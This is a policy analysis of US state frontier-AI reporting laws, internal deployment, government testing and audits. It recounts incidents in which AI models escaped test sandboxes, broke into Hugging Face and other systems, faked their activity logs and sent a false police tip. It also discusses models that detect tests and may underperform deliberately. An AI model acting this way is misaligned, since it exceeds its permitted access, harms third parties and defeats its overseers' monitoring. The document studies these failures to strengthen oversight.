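California's first year of reporting is the only American record so far, and most of it is confidential. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep the companies anonymous.

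A summary that listed no incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious had happened, that any incidents involved only smaller models, or that intruders had stolen weights without injuring anyone.

Leading developers already published much of what the law now requires them to publish. They issued system cards, which can satisfy the duty to publish a report on a new model, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. But a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework or making misleading claims about it. It must also publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and give its reasons, whereas before 2026 it could drop a promise without announcing it.

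This can also make the promises vaguer. Prosecutors can check a promise to "restrict access to the weights to 50 named people" much more easily than a promise of "appropriate access controls." New York tries to counter this by requiring large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it.

Enforcement should be visible to the public, unlike the confidential reports. In each of the three states, only the attorney general can seek penalties for reporting failures, by bringing a civil action. New York and Illinois don't let members of the public sue over violations. California's law doesn't expressly bar such suits, but it also reserves the civil penalties for the attorney general, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

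California may pass incident reports to the federal government or the legislature but does not have to. When Representative Casar asked Anthropic in August 2026 whether it had told any government body about its security incidents, California might already have had a report of them, but SB 53 would not have required the state to tell him.

### Employees as a check

An agency may be unable to tell when a report is false, and it is even less likely to notice when one is missing. The developer's staff can often notice these problems, because a security engineer knows whether the company investigated a breach, and an evaluator knows whether the published results leave out the worst ones.

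SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish these employees for reporting violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly, except with any director or officer whom a report accuses.

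An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the rules on proof favour the employee. The employee has to show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor in what the company did. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Illinois has a similar ban and channel, but SB 315 doesn't include these rules on proof.

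In the stolen-weights case, a whistleblower may be California's best way to learn what happened. The developer has no duty to report the theft, so hiding it doesn't in itself break the law. But SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk includes risks from the "storage" of a model. The law would therefore protect an engineer who went to the attorney general with reasonable cause to think that carelessly stored weights could help someone build a biological weapon. The same would be true if the theft had exposed a breach of the company's own framework.

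The special rules protect only employees, so a contractor who labels data or a technician at a rented data centre might see the theft and have no claim under them. A training engineer who finds a safety problem may not count as risk staff, and so may have no claim either. California's general labour law fills part of this gap, as Kodama and Chen note, because it protects every employee who reports a suspected violation of law, though it helps less when the danger breaks no law.

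New York's act has no whistleblower section, which weakens it because it depends on honest reporting. In Europe, signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and the AI Office runs an online tool for their reports. Since August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law have also had enforceable protection, but many of the people with the most to report work in California.

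Whistleblowing is a poor substitute for inspection. It works only if someone understands what they have seen and is willing to risk their career to report it. It is also more likely to reveal dramatic wrongdoing than smaller lapses, because few people would go to the attorney general about a test that the company should have run for another week.

### Objections to the reporting laws

One objection is that requiring developers to publish their views on contested risks may violate the First Amendment, which limits the American government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is just as contested, and that SB 53 forces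 it to adopt the state's vocabulary.

The argument is strongest against the published frameworks, but even there, a developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and much of what it describes is its own conduct. A confidential report of an incident and its date is closer to the accident reports that governments have long required in other industries. If a court struck down the duty to publish, the duty to inform the state could therefore survive, and the public would lose more information than the government would.

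Other critics expect officials to learn little from the reports. A California incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. An official could not work out from this whether another developer has the same problem. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand logs or test data, or to read the unredacted versions of published documents, which developers must keep for five years.

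This criticism is largely right about the content of the reports, but it underrates their value as alerts. A report lets officials who would otherwise not know about an incident ask questions, warn other agencies or tell the attorney general. The EU Code also requires a root cause analysis, which shows that a law can require more without adding much work, since a competent company would do the analysis anyway.

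A harder problem is who reads the reports. California and Illinois send them to emergency-management agencies, and Illinois also sends them to its attorney general. New York sends them to an office in its Department of Financial Services. None of the three laws requires developers to report to CAISI, which has experience testing these models. New York and Illinois will at least charge large developers for administering their laws, so their agencies could hire specialists without waiting for the state budget.

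The Trump administration's main complaint about state AI laws is that each state may write different rules. A company that operates nationally could in principle face fifty definitions of an incident. An order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome ones, according to CSIS.

So far the states have avoided this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they use "the same core regulatory template", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the three laws amount to a national compliance standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The deadlines differ, but a developer that reports to all three states within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in each. However, the states also copied one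 another's mistakes, including the injury condition for stolen weights.

All three laws also let the state accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would require equivalent independent audits. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract required secrecy about an incident, the developer could have a legal reason not to tell California.

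## Models used inside the company before release

Many legal duties begin only when a developer releases a model. In California and New York, for example, a developer must publish its report on a new model when it makes the model available to a third party. By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, never reach customers.

Officials can find evidence about a released model for themselves, because customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors look for its faults. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside a company produces no such evidence. It may also be more dangerous, because staff often use versions with fewer safeguards and the model may be able to read and change the company's private code and start training runs, none of which a customer's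 chatbot can do.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025. They found gaps, which they call scope ambiguity, static compliance and information asymmetry.

Some rules don't make clear whether they cover internal use. California and New York require large developers to explain how they review risks before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to hours of use, the number of staff or how much the company relies on the results. The Senate bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would not stop the developer from using that model itself. The EU's AI Act probably covers most internal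 use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but that reading is untested.

Static compliance means checking a model at fixed points while the developer keeps changing it. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable. The state laws let the developer decide which changes are big enough to require a new disclosure, so it can treat each one as too small.

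Officials have to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. Under the Senate bill, the government could request code, training data and weights from any covered developer, but not from a company that it didn't know was covered. New York's register of large developers helps, though it doesn't list the models they run internally. Legislators could define "extensively" in a sentence, but closing this gap requires developers to tell officials about their internal models without being asked.

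### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the test computers from the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) named two of the models and said the more capable one was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

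OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents (copies of a model working on their own tasks) to 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team saw both in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand how serious this behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alarm on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

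The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced it on 16 July. By then, the company had contained the intrusion and gone to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its models the next day and told the public on 21 July. The FBI had therefore heard about the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were behind it, as Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reported.

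The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still writing to OpenAI to request a briefing.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between 30 July and 9 September. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless but had not tried to hide what they did. Representative Casar asked whether the three cases Anthropic had reported at that point were the only ones, and the total later reached four.

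Another Anthropic case was less serious but took longer to surface. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had already been released, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

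| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When a government learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July, after signs from May | Hugging Face that week, OpenAI on 19 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face, without the culprit's name | 16 July, and OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | During cybersecurity tests, over a period that Casar had to ask about | Anthropic, apparently while reviewing old test runs | Unclear, since Anthropic had not fully answered Casar's question about this | 30 July to 9 September |
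| False police tip | July | Anthropic, about two months later | Police received the tip in July but learned its origin about two months later | 9 October |

The police had the evidence in July but could not tell that a model had sent it. Only Anthropic's logs could show that, so a government can't rely on victims to report what a model does.

A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" of California's reporting law, and the law did not cover Anthropic's break-ins either, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that because nobody was hurt, the Hugging Face breach could count only under the law's clause on deception. They thought the evidence of deception was uncertain and the required increase in catastrophic risk even harder to show.

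However, they wrote in July and the official spoke on 10 August, before METR reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes deception much easier to argue. Developers should not have to establish such facts before the duty to report begins, because the report is supposed to help officials establish them.

OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for disclosing incidents that they could have kept quiet. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only these two companies had disclosed containment failures, but the silence of other companies didn't show that they had had none. By the end of September, a list in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also included Google and Meta. OpenAI's account was incomplete too. Mission Local recounts that in September, Reuters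 linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

State prosecutors have since used their ordinary powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's attorney general sued the company in November, blaming its lack of safeguards for the hack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). A lawsuit can uncover far more detail than an incident report, but only after the harm has occurred.

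### What developers could disclose

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose 15 items:

| Subject | Item | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to released ones | What safety training they probably had |
| | Scores on public tests of programming and AI research | Sudden gains in the ability to work alone |
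| | Internal models' share of the computing used for in-house inference | How much the company relies on them |
| | Where they differ from public models, for example in hacking | Dangers that may soon reach the public |
| Use | The tasks they do | Whether a faulty model could affect its successors |
| | How long they work without human direction | How far an accident could go before anyone noticed |
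| | The share of changes to the training process that experts review, and how | The chance of catching errors or sabotage |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, logs and human approval | Whether protection matches the risk |
| | Attempts to defeat those safeguards | Whether they would hold |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily staff can monitor the model | Whether the company can trust what it sees |
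| Governance | Prohibited uses | Which dangers the company has considered |
| | Staff rules and channels for raising concerns | Whether a warning would reach someone |
| | Behaviours the company watches for, and planned responses | Whether an alarm would lead to action |
| | How often it reviews its practices | Whether the rules keep up with the models |
| | Who has access | The risk from insiders, and who controls the strongest models |

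If developers won't provide everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: which behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards they have, and how much of the training process experts review. The planned responses would have been the most relevant at OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs in May and June but the tests continued.

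The proposal covers models already on sale if staff also use them for sensitive work, such as research or running core systems. This is sensible because selling a model to customers doesn't make it harmless inside the company. But a report limited to models doing sensitive work could have omitted OpenAI's prototype, which was being tested when it broke out. It would be safer to cover every model that can run code on the company's network, including models being tested.

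### Why the automation of AI research gets special attention

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law. It names five areas of risk, including biological weapons and hacking, but proposes a separate disclosure programme only for automated AI research.

ARI gives three reasons. Faster research speeds up progress in every other dangerous area, and officials may not be able to revise safety standards quickly enough. People also oversee less of the research as models do more of it, so reporting will be harder to set up later. Finally, researchers disagree about whether automation will lead to runaway progress or stall, and the companies with the evidence have reasons to keep it private. Even people who expect a stall should find this last reason persuasive, since the reports would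 help show whether they are right.

Charnock and colleagues describe a more direct danger, that a misaligned or compromised model working on AI research could distort safety studies, plant flaws in code or corrupt the data used to train its successors.

Automation is difficult to measure. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Suppose engineers keep writing 100,000 lines a month while models add 900,000 lines for experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. AI would then write 90% of the code but would have replaced none of the engineers' work. A low share could also understate automation, if models write little code but decide which experiments to run.

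ARI prefers to measure the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, because an auditor can check it. But computing power measures effort, much of which may be wasted. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach used enormous amounts of computing power, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The share can also fall as models improve, because a model that becomes twice as efficient needs half the computing power to do the same automated work.

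The speed-up researchers get from models is closest to what officials want to know, and it is the hardest to measure. Charnock and colleagues cite an average fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic staff who used Mythos Preview. Even if that figure is right, research may not have gone four times as fast. If models speed up half of a project fourfold and the other half is spent waiting for experiments, the project takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the original time, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast. ARI would accept companies' own estimates of this kind only as a supplement.

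Developers could also report how much of the models' work people review. But a company could report that people reviewed everything even if each reviewer approved 400 changes in an eight-hour day, an average of 72 seconds per change. ARI therefore wants developers to show that reviewers have enough time and information to judge the work, and that they can and do step in before it is used.

These figures are more useful together, since neither means much alone. If the share of computing power used for autonomous work doubles in a quarter while the time spent on each review halves, officials have good reason to ask questions.

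### ARI's plan for confidential reports

Under ARI's blueprint, developers would report to the federal government every quarter on the automation of their research, and also within four business days of discovering a material change. The proposal is based on the reporting rules for companies listed on the US stock market. It would apply to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

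The reports would be confidential, but the public would get summaries of the section on safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish combined figures for the industry. Developers would have to keep records that officials could examine if they had questions about a report. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

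The plan improves on the California and New York laws mainly by giving officials access to records. Those laws require only summaries, and Kwon and Casper note that officials have no independent way to verify those summaries. The plan also covers a developer's research as a whole, so a company could not avoid reporting by using several models that each fall below the compute threshold.

The four-day deadline is the weak point because it starts when the developer discovers a change. At OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs in May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage missed their significance. The blueprint's separate duty to report safety incidents promptly would have the same problem. A rule could instead count from when any team records the evidence, which would give companies a reason to make sure warnings reach the right people.

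### The developers' objections

Trade secrets are a legitimate concern. A competitor could learn from figures on computing power that a large training run is under way, and Charnock and colleagues worry that news of one company's shift towards automated research could push others to race. These risks justify keeping reports confidential, but they are a weak argument against reporting itself. California already keeps reports on internal use confidential, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans to regulators before they have a product to sell.

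Arnold and Llerena criticize the confidentiality rules in some state laws, which restrict officials from passing on what they learn about internal use even though the federal government is better placed to act on threats to national security.

Developers can also object that their models change too often for reports to stay accurate. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first, with short reports when little is new. Officials could require developers to compare each model with the version in the last report, rather than with last week's, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. Regular reports can't replace incident reports. Only 70 days passed between the first unauthorised message at OpenAI and the company's public disclosure, so the whole episode could have fallen between two quarterly reports.

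The complaint about unclear thresholds is the most justified, since a company can't know whether it complies with a rule about "extensive" use. Kwon and Casper describe two alternatives. A rule could apply when a model does certain kinds of work, such as work the company relies on, or when it has used a set amount of computing power for inference. A numerical limit is easier to check but may miss a dangerous model that runs briefly, while a rule based on function depends on the company's own account of the model's work. Regulators could combine the two. When a model passes the limit or gains access to sensitive systems, the company would have to send a short notice describing what the model does.

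California's rule on internal use could also discourage testing. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the rule requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a company can report less by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a record that others can hold against them. That seems too optimistic, since outsiders can use the record this way only if they find out what really happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now supports stronger rules, which suggests that at least one developer thinks it can tolerate closer scrutiny.

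## Government testing and independent audits

Officials who receive a developer's report need someone outside the company to check it. Government testers can examine the model, or an independent auditor can compare the company's claims with evidence the public never sees. How much either can establish depends largely on the access the developer gives them.

### What each kind of access can test

The table runs from the shallowest access to the deepest:

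| Access | Claims it can test | Claims it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the product | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and whether known tricks get round the refusals | What the model could do without safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | How good the model is at hacking or biology | Whether the safeguards work, or whether the model is holding back |
| Reasoning, internal activity and weights | Whether the model suspects a test, hides what it knows or has a concealed aim | What staff have used the model for |
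| Documents, logs and staff | Whether the company ran the tests it reports, acted on alarms and guards the weights as promised | Abilities that nobody at the company has looked for |

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards because they learn little from a refusal about what the model can do. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may be unable to, or it may have been trained not to.

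Even without safeguards, a model might deliberately do badly on a test. The reasoning that many models write before they answer sometimes reveals this. Testers can also study the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs), or use its weights to train it further and see whether a missing ability appears. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which two teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The team with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only send queries did not.

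Documents and staff provide evidence that is not available from the model itself, even to someone with a complete copy of its weights, such as the fact that OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alarm in June and let the test continue.

### Government testing before release

CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). SecureWorld counted these five as every major American developer, although Meta was not among them. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes gave it versions with reduced safeguards so it could look for national security risks.

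Some of this work has led to fixes. CAISI and Anthropic found that users could get past the company's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text, and Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release, not how many it completes. That is the right measure, but outsiders can apply it only if they can see the results.

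UK AISI also gets models from developers by agreement. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but weak evidence of what a customer could do with them against a company that monitors its systems.

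### What the White House asks for

In May, the Trump administration considered making reviews compulsory, but the executive order the president signed on 2 June made them voluntary. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The agencies got no authority to approve or block a launch.

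In August, the leading developers agreed to a detailed framework for these reviews. The administration decided not to publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or what its thresholds are (Fortune, 2026). The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from policy advocates, urged the president to release it.

The White House now deals with developers mainly through its Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force of senior officials that President Trump announced on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The name follows an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the force, and its vice chairs are defence undersecretary Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor.

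The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

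The force also oversees the White House accord of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an external auditor or evaluator assess them, and send the reports to an independent board committee.

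The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the SI Force met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would set up internal teams and engage outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then.

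A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on the last day would start a month before the company's minimum standards are due, and the company would write those standards itself. The announced commitments also do not require anyone to send the findings to the government.

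| Check | Status | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests before release | Voluntary agreements | CAISI and the developer |
| White House review framework | Voluntary, text unpublished | Government reviewers |
| External auditor under the accord | Voluntary | Independent committee of the company's board |
| Annual audit in Illinois | Compulsory for large developers from 2028 | The public, through published findings |

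No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. But the administration has other ways to hurt a company, so it is harder to judge whether developers need approval in practice. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", according to SecureWorld. In October the SI Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

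A developer that wants government contracts would probably hesitate to release a model if national security officials objected. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use the company's models, so it isn't evidence that officials have stopped a release. As long as the review framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether developers in a voluntary review need the government's approval in practice to release a model.

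### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more thorough approach than the accord. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

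The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly judges a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** requires fewer assumptions still, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
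- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1, and the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon. Even if every company followed this advice, an auditor could not yet rule out that a company had seriously misled the auditor. The levels would still be useful because they would make this limit explicit, whereas under the accord, a week of interviews and a six-month technical investigation could both count as an external assessment.

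An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds. They also propose combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

Illinois was the first state to require audits by law. From 2028, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This requirement is firmer than the accord because it recurs and does not depend on a company's goodwill. But Anthropic had three new unreleased models in the last four months covered by its December figures, so an annual audit could miss the entire period when staff were using one of them.

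### How many runs a test needs

If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 runs on average, an auditor needs about 30,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The chance that n runs all go well is 0.9999^n, which falls to 0.05 when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999. For the same 95% chance at other low failure rates, the number of runs needed is about three divided by the failure rate.

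Thirty thousand runs is a lot for a test that lasts a few days. An auditor with three days would need about 417 copies of the model running around the clock if each run takes an hour, and more than 3,300 if each takes eight. At $168 a run, the median cost in UK AISI's hardest test, the runs would cost about $5 million.

If a model fails in one run out of 10,000, an auditor who can do only 500 runs has less than a 5% chance of seeing a failure. If all 500 runs go well, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails in fewer than about one run in 167. If customers and staff run the same model a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

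The number of runs needed may be higher. Repeating one task 30,000 times tests only that task, and an auditor who overlooks half of the failures needs twice as many runs. But a skilled tester doesn't choose tasks at random, and may find a rare failure quickly by choosing tasks likely to trigger it.

Auditors can find rare failures at lower cost by searching developers' logs, because developers run their models far more often than an auditor could. Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests covered 141,006 runs. If the three break-ins it had disclosed by August all came from that set, they happened about once in 47,000 runs. An auditor making 30,000 new runs under the same conditions would have had only about a 47% chance of seeing one. However, the auditor has to know that the logs are accurate, and OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs.

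The only outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not run the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance.

Goyal and colleagues also tested how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internal activity each probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was.

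How much deeper access helped depended on the task. More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internal layers was decisive in catching a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, while additional queries and larger probes helped modestly. When the probes were tested on unfamiliar kinds of lies, deeper access did not always help, but larger probes did.

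A developer that refuses deep access could therefore sometimes offer more queries and computing power instead. The study can't show how much more would be enough for frontier models, because two of its three tasks used small classifiers and even the largest probe had only 200,000 parameters. It also did not vary access to documents or logs, and no number of queries would show whether a company had left bad results out of a report.

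### Models that recognise tests

The sampling calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but that assumption is getting weaker. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. But suppose a model failed once in 10,000 ordinary runs and always behaved well when it suspected a test. If it suspected 96% of tests, it would fail in only one test run in 250,000, and an auditor would need about 750,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

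A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation, and the models then broke into real systems, discounting evidence that the systems were real. Test results can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as hide one.

Auditors can make tests more realistic, but developers may then train models that are better at detecting them. Examining records of real work and checking a model's activations for signs that it has identified a likely test are more promising approaches. Both require more access than an ordinary customer has.

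### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR could see examples that the public version left out.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

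The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public version would have reached the same overall conclusion about risk but would have trusted the monitoring too much.

METR's reasoning is more useful to a government than its verdict. A model that is safe because its safeguards work may stay safe as it becomes more capable, but if it is safe because it can't do much harm, officials have to check again whenever the developer builds a stronger one. Anthropic had built stronger models by the end of November, so the July conclusion might already have been out of date. Officials could not have known that from an auditor's certificate with only the words "low risk".

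### Who pays the auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an external assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she stands to gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but her examples are convincing. A firm might help design a company's controls and then assess its own work favourably, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment.

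Both problems get worse when the audited company pays the auditor, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to soften its findings. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

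Some of these authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI developers, and more auditing would mean more work for them. But they argue for restrictions on how auditors earn money and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. For example, a state could choose the auditors itself and pay them from a fee on large developers, similar to the fees New York and Illinois will charge for administering their laws.

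A publicly funded tester can still be subject to political influence. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and White House officials forced out one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Such an agency could come under pressure to treat a company harshly during a political dispute, or leniently if the president favours it.

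A state could reduce both risks by using government testers alongside private auditors, because developers don't pay CAISI's staff and the White House doesn't choose the auditors. Both groups would need access to the same evidence. Otherwise, when their findings differed, officials could not tell whether one group was biased or had seen less evidence.

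## Inspectors inside the companies

Government testers and private auditors depend largely on what a developer gives them, while an inspector can go and look. Presence on site, a right to enter and see, and a power to order changes can each exist without the others, though people usually picture inspection as all three. A consultant may work in the building but have no right to stay once the company ends the contract. A regulator abroad may have a legal right to documents without ever visiting. A minister may be able to stop a product that no official has examined.

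Inspectors on site notice things they would not have known to ask about. A right of access matters when a company refuses to let them see something, and the power to order changes matters when they and the company have the same evidence but disagree about it.

### Nuclear plants, banks and international safeguards

| | US nuclear resident inspectors | US bank examiners | International nuclear safeguards |
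|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Permanent, with an office at the plant | Permanent at the largest banks, visits elsewhere | Mostly visits, with cameras and seals in between |
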